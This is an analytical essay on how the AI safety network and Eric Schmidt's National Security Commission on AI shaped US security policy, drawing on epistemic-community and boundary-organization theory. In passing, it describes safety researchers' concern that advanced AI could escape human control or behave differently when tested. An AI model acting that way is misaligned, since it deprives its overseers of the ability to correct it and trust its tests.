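# How expert networks carried AI risk concerns into security policymaking

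## Epistemic communities, boundary organizations and the AI safety network

Worry about catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began outside government. Researchers, writers on internet forums and a few donors developed these ideas during the 2000s and 2010s, and few officials took notice. From 2018, some of the ideas appeared in government policy, mostly American and mostly concerned with security. Congress created a commission on AI and national security that year. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Britain and the United States opened institutes to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. In 2026, frontier model testing moved to the National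 Security Agency, and the Trump administration rejected the network of AI safety organizations.

That network, usually called the AI safety community, consists of the researchers, donors and organizations mainly concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its influence on policy is hard to determine. Members have reason to claim credit and opponents have reason to assign blame, so both are likely to exaggerate it. Governments also had their own motives, chiefly rivalry with China. International relations scholars have studied the same question about ozone chemists, whale biologists and nuclear strategists, and their concepts apply fairly well to AI, though a few fit poorly.

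### What an epistemic community is

The standard definition comes from the political scientist Peter M. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that domain needs. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

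- values, or "principled beliefs", which give them a reason to act together at all;
- causal beliefs, about what produces the problem and which policies would lead to which outcomes;
- notions of validity, the criteria by which they weigh evidence, which they set among themselves;
- a policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at particular problems in the belief that human welfare will improve as a result.

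A group must have all four features to count as an epistemic community. Economists share training and methods but not commitments, so they are a profession, though Keynesian economists could form an epistemic community within it. Interest groups share commitments but not a causal understanding. Haas proposes a severe test for telling epistemic communities from interest groups. If evidence undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. In the special issue's study of whaling, the whale biologists (the epistemic community), the managers of the whaling industry (an economic interest group) and the environmentalists (a lobbying coalition) all wanted to shape the same rules.

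Haas studies the political influence of epistemic communities and sets aside whether their advice is correct, so a group can meet his definition even if it is wrong. This is convenient for studying AI policy, because researchers can ask whether the safety community influenced a policy without first settling whether advanced AI threatens human survival.

Officials listen to such experts partly because government had become more technical well before AI arrived. The US federal government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983. But the main reason in Haas's account is uncertainty, which arises when decision makers lack adequate information about a situation or the general knowledge to judge where different courses of action would lead. They can list possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Ordinary political skills, such as guessing a rival's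 intentions, do not help much because decision makers need an explanation of some physical or social process. For example, political experience could not have told a minister in the 1980s whether refrigerants were damaging the ozone layer.

Officials do not always notice that they are in this position. It often takes a crisis or shock to break their habits, and experts can sometimes cause that shock by publishing a finding that reaches the news. Once officials ask for advice, experts can explain causes and effects, show how one problem connects with others, and draft policies. They can also tell a government what its interests are. This may be their greatest power, because a state that does not yet know what it wants from a new technology can learn it from whoever explains the technology first.

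Haas also gives a less flattering account of why leaders listen to experts. Some contributors to the special issue expected leaders to defer to anyone with credible technical advice. Others expected them to defer only when the advice served ends they already had, such as justifying a decision or having someone to blame if it went wrong. Haas does not choose between these views, but he notes that experts whom leaders call in for political reasons sometimes move the policy towards goals the leaders never had in mind. Much of the argument over AI policy is about which of these accounts fits. If a president already wants to restrict China's computing power, an expert report in favour of restriction may change nothing, or only the details, which can matter a good deal in an export rule.

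*Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (Adler and Haas, 1992), the special issue's conclusion, describes the spread of ideas as something close to natural selection. Experts produce a new policy idea, which spreads to other groups and countries. Governments select some ideas and pass over others, for political reasons as much as intellectual ones. The selected ideas persist mainly through institutions that the experts helped to create. Haas writes that the ideas would be sterile without people to carry them, and these people gain influence by taking up posts in advisory and regulatory bodies. Appointments, secondments and new offices therefore deserve at least as much attention as speeches and reports when tracing influence.

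Contributors to the epistemic communities account pointed out limits to it themselves. One of them, G. John Ikenberry, studied the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War and found that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from political conflict. Frontier AI in the 2020s is among the most politically charged technical subjects. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, later criticized most of the research for focusing narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. The single cases are the worse problem, because a scholar who picks one expert group will tend to pick one whose advice prevailed.

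### Nuclear arms control as the model case

The case closest to AI is nuclear strategy, which Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced from American experts to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It resembles AI in its lack of direct evidence. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on theories and abstract models to predict what such a war would be like and how to control it. This gave the people who built the models unusual authority, and no battlefield record could contradict them.

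The group drew its members from two sources. The first was the RAND Corporation, the research organization that advised the US Air Force, where the logician Albert Wohlstetter wrote two reports, on the vulnerability of American bombers and then of missiles. Economists there and elsewhere, including Thomas Schelling, analyzed the standoff with the Soviet Union as a formal problem of choice in which both sides could lose. The second source was physics. Veterans of the wartime laboratories met again in military "summer studies" and later on the President's Science Advisory Committee. The physicist-engineer Jerome Wiesner directed the staff of a large 1957 government study of defence against nuclear attack, and later wrote that its conclusions convinced him that no one could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war. He became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961.

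Their causal theory contradicted military common sense. If each side can still retaliate after absorbing an attack, neither gains by striking first. A side that fears being disarmed by a first strike has a reason to shoot early in a crisis. Missile defence can therefore increase the danger, because it threatens the other side's ability to retaliate, and that side responds by building more missiles. On this view, safety depends on both countries leaving their cities open to attack. According to Adler, most senior officers found such theories odd, since they seemed to imply that American planners should perhaps not even target Soviet forces.

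The US government nonetheless chose this theory as the basis for its negotiations. Persuading the Soviets took longer. Scientists from both blocs had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. At an official conference of experts in Geneva in 1958, Western participants often said, optimistically, that they should be able to persuade their counterparts by logical argument. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued against missile defence to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin rejected the argument because he thought defence was plainly the moral choice. Five years later the two governments signed a treaty that limited each side to two defensive sites with a hundred interceptors each. It stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002, well after most of the original strategists had left public life.

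Adler sets the evolutionary account of how the theory led to the treaty against structural realism, which explains what states do by the distribution of power among them. A realist could point out that by 1972 the two arsenals were roughly equal, defences were expensive and did not work well, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear an American lead in the technology. Those facts could explain why both sides wanted some agreement. They explain less well why the agreement took the form it did, since neither expense nor parity would lead a government to conclude that protecting its own cities is dangerous. The theory probably influenced the terms of the agreement more than the decision to seek one.

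Adler's account also suggests that experts can disagree somewhat among themselves and still have influence, as long as they agree on what they oppose. The arms controllers were several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. These included strategists who thought a nuclear war winnable and a peace movement that wanted disarmament, although the peace movement occasionally helped the arms controllers.

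People in the AI safety network know this history and have taken it as a model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends the article, *The emergence of cooperation*, as proof that expert communities can influence powerful institutions through strategic action, and calls the arms controllers similar in many ways to effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and it has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. A reader replied that they had already drawn lessons from the article for the governance of military AI. This exchange is evidence of intent but does not show that the plan worked. It does make coincidence a weaker explanation when members of the network later take advisory posts.

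It is less clear how far this model applies to AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want AI researchers to take up the arms controllers' role, but they repeat three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison listed in 2023: private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear weapons development; AI is digital and needs less physical infrastructure; and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They add that AI is harder to verify. Inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring its neutron emissions, but they have no comparable way to examine the inside of an AI model. The role of companies matters most for the experts' influence, because the strategists of the 1950s advised the government that owned the weapons, while AI safety experts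 advise a government about products that companies own, and some of them work for those companies.

### Boundary-work, boundary objects and boundary organizations

The epistemic communities approach treats experts as people who carry knowledge into politics. Sociologists of science were more interested in the line between knowledge and politics and in who draws it. In 1983 Thomas Gieryn coined the term boundary-work for scientists' efforts to distinguish science from non-science, usually to gain authority or funds, exclude competitors or prevent outside interference. Scientists draw the line differently depending on their opponent. In Gieryn's best-known example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was practical and empirical when arguing against the clergy, but pure and theoretical when arguing against engineers.

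Boundary-work also takes place between experts and regulators. An adviser who says that a laboratory only measures a danger and leaves the response to elected officials is drawing a line that protects both parties, because the laboratory keeps its reputation for neutrality and the officials keep the decision. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, notes a worry that such flexible boundaries may put important values and interests at risk, since anyone can redraw them. But Guston's introduction also cites earlier studies of regulatory agencies in which blurring the boundary between science and politics could produce better policymaking than the obvious remedy of deliberately separating them.

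In a 1989 study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer proposed one explanation of what holds the two sides together as the line between them blurs. The museum's director wanted data for a theory of evolution, its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted a record of a vanishing Californian wilderness, and trappers wanted money. They could work together without adopting each other's purposes because they all used the same specimens, standard forms and maps of the state. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, meaning things flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all the groups to recognise.

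AI policy has many boundary objects. One is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Safety researchers treat it as a rough stand-in for dangerous abilities, government lawyers as a number they can write into a rule, and companies as a line to plan around. Results from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, work in a similar way. These objects let a contested idea enter policy without anyone having to win the argument about it. They also make influence harder to trace, since an official who adopts a threshold may not accept the theory behind it, or even have heard of it.

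David Guston asked what kind of organization could maintain boundary objects. The Belfer Center's *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, which Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000) wrote after a meeting at Rutgers University in December 1999, describes boundary organizations as institutions that straddle the shifting divide between politics and science. They take their incentives from principals (the people they act for) on both sides and produce something for both. The workshop's five case studies covered "candidate" boundary organizations, and the report only hypothesizes that such organizations help useful knowledge cross that divide. Guston then set three criteria. A boundary organization gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use boundary objects; it involves people from both sides and professionals who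 mediate between them; and it stands at the frontier between science and politics, with a distinct line of accountability to each.

Later writers defined boundary organizations more loosely. White and colleagues (2010) apply the term to institutions such as policy-relevant research centres that sit where research and political decision-making overlap, a description that fits many Washington think tanks. Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010), in *Toward a general theory of boundary work*, studied an international network of agricultural research centres and found three arrangements especially important: who takes part, how the body governs itself, and what boundary objects it uses. The concept has become common enough in international relations that Bernstein and Compagnon (2017) raise the question of its usefulness in the subtitle of *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*.

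The strict version is the useful one for AI because it requires accountability. A think tank that lives on philanthropic grants and briefs Congress works at the boundary, but it answers to its donors and board, and Congress cannot dismiss anyone there. A government testing institute answers to a minister or a secretary, but it is less clear which scientific body it answers to, especially if it depends on companies for access to their models. Neither easily meets the third criterion. This gap in accountability also raises suspicions of regulatory capture, in which an interest group steers public policy away from the public interest and towards its own.

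### The AI safety community

The AI safety network began as a very small circle, which Campos and Schiff trace to two organizations in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, but from 2005 the institute worked instead on the danger that such an AI might pose. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute to study risks to human survival in general. Members of the two groups talked on mailing lists for more than a decade, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew on those conversations. Researchers still use the groups' terms "alignment", the problem of making a system's goals fit human values, and "corrigibility", roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it.

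The circle was close to the industry from the start. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, the first company with the stated aim of building general AI. By the early 2010s the circle had its own culture, the "rationalists", centred on the blog LessWrong, and from 2011 it increasingly overlapped with effective altruism. Campos and Schiff also record a standing criticism that only a minority of the people at the two founding institutes had a background in technical AI research. This bears on the "recognised expertise" in the definition of an epistemic community, and for a long time the circle's expertise was recognised mainly by its own members.

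Ahmed and colleagues described how the community reproduces itself in a 2024 study of its "epistemic culture", a term for the habits by which a field makes and certifies knowledge. Their method was qualitative. They analysed four sites of activity and asked how social, intellectual and organizational practices keep the community going:

- Online community-building, through forums where members debate and post research and through career advice that directs students towards jobs in AI companies, research and policy.
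- Forecasting of when AI will reach various levels of ability and what will follow.
- Research papers on AI safety, many of which circulate on the same forums.
- Prize competitions, which pay people to work on the community's questions.

Each of these reinforces the others. A student reads the forums, follows the career advice, joins a company or a policy office, and keeps reading the forums. Ahmed and colleagues think the community keeps its influence on the debate because its members are spread across industry, universities and policy organizations. This matches the mechanism in the older theory, in which the people who carry a community's ideas take up posts. Forecasting also fits the theory, perhaps better than the study's framework shows. Uncertain officials can list outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, and a community that publishes forecasts supplies those probabilities,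 whether or not they are accurate.

The study is weaker as evidence of influence on policy. Its definition of an epistemic community requires shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, but not the common causal beliefs or the policy enterprise that Haas required. It aims to describe the community's culture and does not trace how a particular idea became a particular rule. It also deliberately excludes the parallel "AI ethics" community, whose members concentrate on present harms such as discrimination. Without that comparison, a reader cannot tell which practices are specific to AI safety and which are common to young fields with internet access and sponsors.

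The AI safety network has unusually few sponsors. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into the field through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved later that year when his exchange went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the steadier donor. Relying on one or two sources of money makes the network easier to trace than most, because grants have dates, amounts and recipients, but it also makes the network easier to accuse.

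### Is it one community?

One objection is that people in the AI safety network disagree too much to count as one community. Some take jobs at the companies that build frontier models, hoping to make the models safer, while others regard those companies as the source of the danger. Campos and Schiff describe the tension as structural, because part of the movement has tried to advance safety by helping to advance highly capable AI. The same chapter also quotes the opposite criticism, that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

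Both complaints have some merit, and the four shared features help show where. Nearly everyone in the network shares the value of giving priority to preventing catastrophe. On causal beliefs, members agree in general terms that advanced systems could escape human control or help someone commit mass murder, but they disagree on how soon, by which route and how suddenly. The founding institutes expected progress to accelerate sharply at some point and thought alignment would be extremely difficult, while many people who entered the field later hold milder views. Members are most divided on the policy enterprise, where export controls, mandatory testing, voluntary commitments and outright pauses all have supporters. The network is not obviously more divided than the arms controllers were around 1960, who went on to achieve a treaty.

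Shared notions of validity are the AI safety network's weak point as an epistemic community. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something terrible, even under pressure and even if it behaves differently when tested. Such evidence needs outside checking. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations or remaining risks. The pilot is weak evidence because it covered only ten papers, relied on a single coder and had no comparison group from ordinary machine learning. The confidence interval for independent verification runs up to 28 per cent. Still, the results suggest that people in the field are candid about doubt but have few agreed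 ways of resolving it.

That makes Haas's test of withdrawal hard to apply. Experts are supposed to leave the debate when the facts contradict their causal beliefs, but many of the community's central beliefs concern systems that do not exist yet. Campos and Schiff similarly note that some of the movement's concerns may bear out only in the future, which leaves it short of feedback on whether its efforts work. If a member keeps campaigning after ten quiet years, an outsider could not easily tell whether that person is an expert waiting for the relevant evidence or an activist ignoring it. More concrete claims, such as that a given model helps a novice with a given laboratory task, can be tested, and they show more about how the community responds to contrary evidence.

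Employment raises a similar doubt, which the ozone case partly answers. Haas notes that corporate atmospheric scientists held to their findings against their employer's immediate economic interest. So a safety researcher's job at an AI company does not settle whether the researcher's beliefs simply follow the company's interests, and neither does a think tank's grant from a donor with shares in such a company settle that question for the think tank.

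On balance, the AI safety community loosely fits the definition of an epistemic community. It is a set of factions with common values, partly common causal beliefs and immature standards of evidence. That is enough to make the theory useful, as long as nobody treats the community as a single actor with a plan, for example by crediting the whole network with a clause drafted by a congressional aide with a background in effective altruism.

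### Did great power competition get in the way?

*Existential Risk* (Kalish, 2025), a William & Mary thesis, is the most direct attempt to apply the theory of epistemic communities to AI. Kalish compares the United States and China from 2015 to 2024 and asks why a transnational coalition of researchers, scientists and advocates failed to achieve lasting policy influence in either country. Kalish concludes that the coalition had many attributes of an epistemic community, but that competition between great powers limited what it could achieve. In the United States, the Biden administration was receptive at first, but political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a renewed view of AI as a strategic asset followed. In China, the state supported principles of AI ethics and gave experts a place in its institutions, then put ideological conformity and national security first.

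Studying two countries answers one of the older complaints about this literature, and the finding agrees with Haas's original concession that the distribution of power affects how far experts' preferences show up in state behaviour. Two parts of the argument are questionable, however. First, "lasting" influence is a demanding standard. An executive order that a later president revokes still bound companies while it was in force, and it may leave offices and staff behind. Second, competition can help proposals as well as obstruct them. Where a safety argument and a strategic argument recommend the same act, rivalry with China can push through a proposal that would have failed on its safety merits alone. Restrictions on chip exports are the obvious candidate. In such cases the community may look far more powerful than it is, because it happened to favour what the state was already inclined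 to do. The thesis explains failures well but has more trouble explaining these successes.

### Four questions and three grades of evidence

Haas recommends a "straightforward but painstaking" procedure for showing that experts influenced policy. The researcher identifies the community's members and their beliefs, then follows their activities and their effect on decision makers at particular times. The researcher also identifies credible alternatives that the experts' influence ruled out, and looks for other explanations of what the decision makers did. Further evidence comes from comparing places where the community was active with places where it was not, and the years before it arrived with the years after. Political scientists now call the core of this method "process tracing", which means testing a claim of influence against dated documents, movements of people and rival explanations.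 Applying it to AI safety and security policy means answering four questions.

Tracing an expert network's influence on policy requires a specific idea, such as a particular threshold, test or list of chips, whose earlier history researchers can look up. The general claim that AI is dangerous was widespread in newspapers by 2023, so its presence in a policy document doesn't show that the network put it there.

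The people who carry AI risk concerns into security policymaking may be authors, witnesses at hearings, fellows on loan to an agency or officials who came from the network. Their funding matters because it shows who wanted the work to exist, though it does not show that the donor chose the conclusions.

The question is which official act followed: a rule, an order, a contract, a new office or an appointment. Meetings and mentions in speeches do not count, though they may help show when an idea arrived.

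The hardest of the four questions is whether the change would have happened anyway, and enthusiasts and critics both tend to skip it. Useful comparisons include what the agency had planned before the experts appeared, what other lobbies were asking for, and what similar governments did without the same network.

The answers will seldom be equally firm, and it helps to grade them:

| Grade | What the evidence contains |
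|---|---|
| Documented | A dated record, or the account of an official who took part, ties a particular person or text to a particular provision. |
| Probable | Members held the right posts at the right time and the provision matches their proposal in detail, but no record shows the decision itself. |
| Possible | The idea was in circulation and the state did something similar, while other groups or motives could explain the act equally well. |

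Claims within the arms control case can earn different grades. It is documented that the American government took the strategists' theory into its negotiations, but it is probable at best that the theory then changed Soviet minds, given the other concerns Soviet leaders had in 1972. A grade of "documented" also does not answer the fourth question, whether the policy would have existed without the expert's influence. For example, a record may prove that an outside expert drafted a clause for a decision the president had already made. The expert's influence would be real, but the policy would have existed without it.

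Influence is also harder to trace in security policy, because agencies classify their deliberations and officials who talk to journalists usually have a stake in the story. The public record therefore shows more of the organizations that publish, such as think tanks and grantmakers with online databases, than of the companies and officials who make their case in private. The people who appear most often in grant records and reports may be the most influential or just the best documented.

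## Eric Schmidt and the National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

The AI safety community had rivals for the government's attention, and one of them, Eric Schmidt, was much better placed in 2018. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. From 2019 he also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He and the people around him agreed with safety researchers that AI would transform the world, but they mainly feared that China would get ahead. Their commission had legal standing, a budget and direct access to the committees that write defence law, but it got only part of what it asked for.

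### A mandate to compete

Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The preface to the commission's *Final Report* (March 2021) lists the subjects that the act told the commissioners to examine, with national competitiveness first, ways to sustain a technological advantage second, and the risks of military use and ethical concerns further down. So Congress had framed the work around competition before anyone appointed a commissioner. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) said that people in national security had already been discussing the commission's subjects for months or years, and that the commission would help lay out a blueprint.

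The title of that article gives the commission's original budget and duration. The law required a first report by February 2019, but the commissioners didn't start work until that spring and delivered the report in July. Congress later gave them an extra year.

Members of Congress appointed twelve of the fifteen commissioners, the defence secretary two and the commerce secretary one, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. Four commissioners worked for large technology companies: Andrew Jassy at Amazon, Andrew Moore at Google, Safra Catz at Oracle and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, according to Multichannel News' *Mignon Clyburn Named to Artificial Intelligence Commission*. Jason Matheny, the founding director of a Georgetown research centre on technology and security, was also a commissioner.

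The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, thought this membership improper. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC, Winters (2022) objects that Google, Oracle and Amazon regularly compete for defence contracts and stood to profit from the commission's advice. Schmidt had the most extensive interests. His financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far longer than his colleagues', and EPIC could not obtain any of it. He had also invested early in Rebellion Defense, a contractor that develops AI for the military. These are conflicts of interest, though they do not show that any commissioner shaped a recommendation to suit an employer.

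### The lawsuit over secrecy

In September 2019, EPIC asked the commission for its records and advance notice of its meetings, and sued two weeks later. EPIC said the commission had held several meetings in private and published no agendas or minutes. Lawfare quoted a commentator who complained that outsiders knew only that appointed people had met to discuss these subjects.

*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) concerned two open-government laws. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to hand over existing records on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers as they go. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden refused to dismiss EPIC's FOIA claims. The government then argued that a body subject to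 FOIA could not also be subject to FACA.

McFadden rejected that argument on 1 June 2020, in a second ruling from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020). As a fallback, the government had claimed an exemption for committees made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The commissioners were federal employees on paper, but McFadden pointed out that the commission was temporary by law, that all its members had day jobs, and that it met in full only every other month, with monthly working groups in between. He held that the commission had to give timely notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. EPIC's claims under the Administrative Procedure Act failed because that act covers only bodies with substantial independent authority, which the commission lacked.

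The first public meeting followed on 20 July 2020 (EPIC, *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting*, 2020), and EPIC announced a settlement a year later (EPIC, 2021). The preface to the commission's report presents these events as a commitment to transparency, citing more than 2,500 released pages and five public sessions totalling about 15 hours, but does not mention that a judge had ordered the openness. The order came fairly late. The commission had already published its first interim report in November 2019, before the public could attend any of its meetings.

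According to Winters, the released papers include a presentation to the commissioners in which an outside group framed American AI policy as direct competition with China and argued that the United States was adopting AI too slowly.

### The race, and the chapter on reliability

People who see AI development as a race between countries believe that AI will be a major source of economic and military power, so the country that develops and adopts it fastest will gain an advantage that others may struggle to reverse. China has announced that it means to lead by 2030. They therefore argue that the American government should spend more, train and admit more engineers, and put AI to military use sooner. They consider delay the worst mistake, which puts them at odds with much of the AI safety community, whose main worry is haste.

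The final report follows this reasoning closely. It describes China as the first challenger since the Second World War to threaten America's technological dominance, and with it America's economic and military power, as VentureBeat reported in *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The trade publication Inside Defense observed that the report presented most of its findings in terms of competition with China. The commission's outline, *The Final Report*, shows two parts of eight chapters each, one on defending America and the other on winning the technology competition.

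The first part includes chapters on civil liberties, the risks of autonomous weapons, and the reliability of AI systems. The reliability chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, acknowledges that AI systems are often brittle near the limits of their competence, that those limits are hard to identify in advance, and that attackers can exploit them. It adds that users may trust the systems too much or too little. Safety researchers could have endorsed most of what the commission proposed here. The commission wanted more research on robustness and on interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its outputs), aggressive stress testing, and a review mechanism for the most sensitive or high-risk systems. It also wanted each security agency and armed service to have a full-time official responsible for these matters.

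The chapter gives a different reason for these measures, however, which is that faster adoption depends on reliability. It opens with the warning that if AI systems fail unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. The chapter's summary does not mention systems that might escape human control, and its examples of AI are systems for perception and classification, a reasonable choice in early 2021.

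Safety takes up a slightly larger share of the commission's *Draft Final Report* (2021) by pages than by chapters. The chapter on autonomous weapons ran nine pages, longer than any of the other five chapters before the one on reliability. The commissioners therefore paid some attention to danger, but they mostly had in mind weapons that misfire or start a war by accident, and they treated such risks as problems to manage while competing.

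### Three recommendations and what became of them

The commission was well equipped to influence legislation because it sent Congress recommendations throughout its life, in interim reports and quarterly memoranda, and supplied draft statutes and executive orders for officials to use. In September 2021 it announced on Twitter that its work had inspired hundreds of bills, some of them already law. In *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, its executive director later told senators that Congress had passed many of its legislative recommendations. These statements suggest that the commission had influence but don't establish it, because they come from the commission and its director and don't link specific recommendations to specific provisions. Three recommendations are easier to trace.

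The final report's chapter on innovation calls for a national AI research infrastructure that "democratizes access to the resources that fuel AI" by giving universities and small firms the computing power and data that only large companies could afford. The *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, which became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the report, had already set up a task force to plan such a resource. The final report therefore cannot have led to the task force, but the commission's earlier advice may have. According to the report's preface, the defence act that contained the Initiative Act adopted several of the commission's recommendations.

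Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, had also urged Washington, in *National AI Research Resource*, to lead a joint task force of public agencies, universities and companies that would set up a "National Research Cloud". The task force that Congress created had equal numbers of members from those three sectors, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which led it with the White House science office. This matches Stanford's request at least as well as the commission's, so the commission's influence on the task force's creation is only *possible*. The evidence is stronger that the commission influenced how the plan was later presented, because the NSF describes the task force's final report of January 2023 as a way to "democratize access to the resources essential" to AI research, which is almost the wording of the commission's chapter. The project has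 continued since the White House changed parties, and the second Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* keeps the pilot version going and calls for a lasting operation.

**New methods of testing.** In its chapter on reliability, the commission wrote that traditional testing cannot show that AI will perform as intended and that "an entirely new type" will be needed. It asked the Defense Department to build a framework with continuous testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023), a study for the Air Force, quotes that passage in its summary, which shows that the idea reached the department's advisers. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental test and evaluation issued that February, calls for tests of how people and machines work together and of "calibrated trust", which is close to the commission's worry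 about people trusting machines too much or too little.

The two documents do resemble each other, but only in general ways. Any department that buys AI systems needs a way to test them, and military engineers could see without the commission's help that old methods fitted badly. The documents also appeared four years apart. The grade for the guidebook is *possible*.

The commission's race argument was popular with both parties, but its largest requests mostly failed. The commission described $40 billion for AI research and development as a "modest down payment". According to Winters, the Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for civilian AI research and development for 2022. The commission's report also called for a new White House body to plan technology competition with China. In his 2023 statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, Bajraktari was still asking Congress for $32 billion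 in non-defence research money and for a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president.

The commission's influence on defence legislation in general is *probable*. It had the right people in place and wrote usable drafts, and both its preface and its director report adoption. Comparing those drafts with the statutes clause by clause would test this better than counting bills.

### Salaries in the White House science office

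Schmidt also had less public ties to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. Politico reported on them in March 2022. According to *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office*, a summary of the main findings in Becker's Hospital Review, more than a dozen of the office's employees had been associates of Schmidt, and his charitable arm, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid two of them. The office's former general counsel said that attempts to have Schmidt Futures pay staff had raised significant ethical concerns.

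A second Politico article in December described a wider arrangement, which Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, set out in a letter to the director of the science office (Grassley, 2023). The Federation of American Scientists placed fellows across the administration and paid them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Schmidt Futures, legally a company, could not fund such posts directly but gave money to the federation's programme. In an internal August 2021 email, a White House official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, who spent six weeks as a fellow before becoming the science office's acting chief of staff. Politico counted more than two dozen officials whose salaries Schmidt had helped to fund. Grassley demanded the office's records because Schmidt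 had investments in AI companies, including Rebellion Defense.

Some retellings went further than the findings. The Washington Times (2022) placed all two dozen jobs in the White House and wrote that Schmidt Futures covered the salaries. Grassley's letter, which relies on the same reporting, places the jobs across the administration and notes that Schmidt Futures was one of more than twenty backers of the federation's programme. The shared funding favours Schmidt, as does the law, which permits staff on loan to draw outside salaries. The science office's lawyers also applied some restraint by urging one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

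The email and the general counsel's account document the indirect funding, but none of these reports links a paid fellow to a particular AI rule or order. The science office co-chaired the task force on the research resource while these fellows were there, but Congress had ordered that task force before Biden took office.

### The commission's private successor

The commission closed in 2021, and that year Schmidt and Bajraktari founded a private organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to continue its work. Robert Work was also involved, and a Schmidt family fund provided money. Bajraktari told the Senate that Henry Kissinger had urged them to start it, modeled on a 1950s project that Kissinger led with Nelson Rockefeller. A court had just opened the commission to public scrutiny under disclosure laws that EPIC invoked, but those laws do not cover private organizations.

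SCSP has been inconsistent on regulation, but less hostile to it than its critics suggest. Winters cites an SCSP blog post that attributed protective AI rules to "virtue signaling". In the Senate statement, however, Bajraktari proposed that existing regulators concentrate on uses of AI with large consequences for society, good or bad, and suggested that a central authority might eventually fill the gaps.

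When the second Trump administration issued its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) said in *SCSP Welcomes White House's AI Action Plan as an Important Step* (2025) that the plan's main aims broadly matched its own long-held vision. Another SCSP post, *Winning the AI Race*, claims that the plan closely matches SCSP's recommendations, but it also says that the plan reinforces the administration's "existing strategy" of American dominance in AI, which is a good reason to doubt that the plan's aims came from SCSP. SCSP's influence on the plan is *possible* at most.

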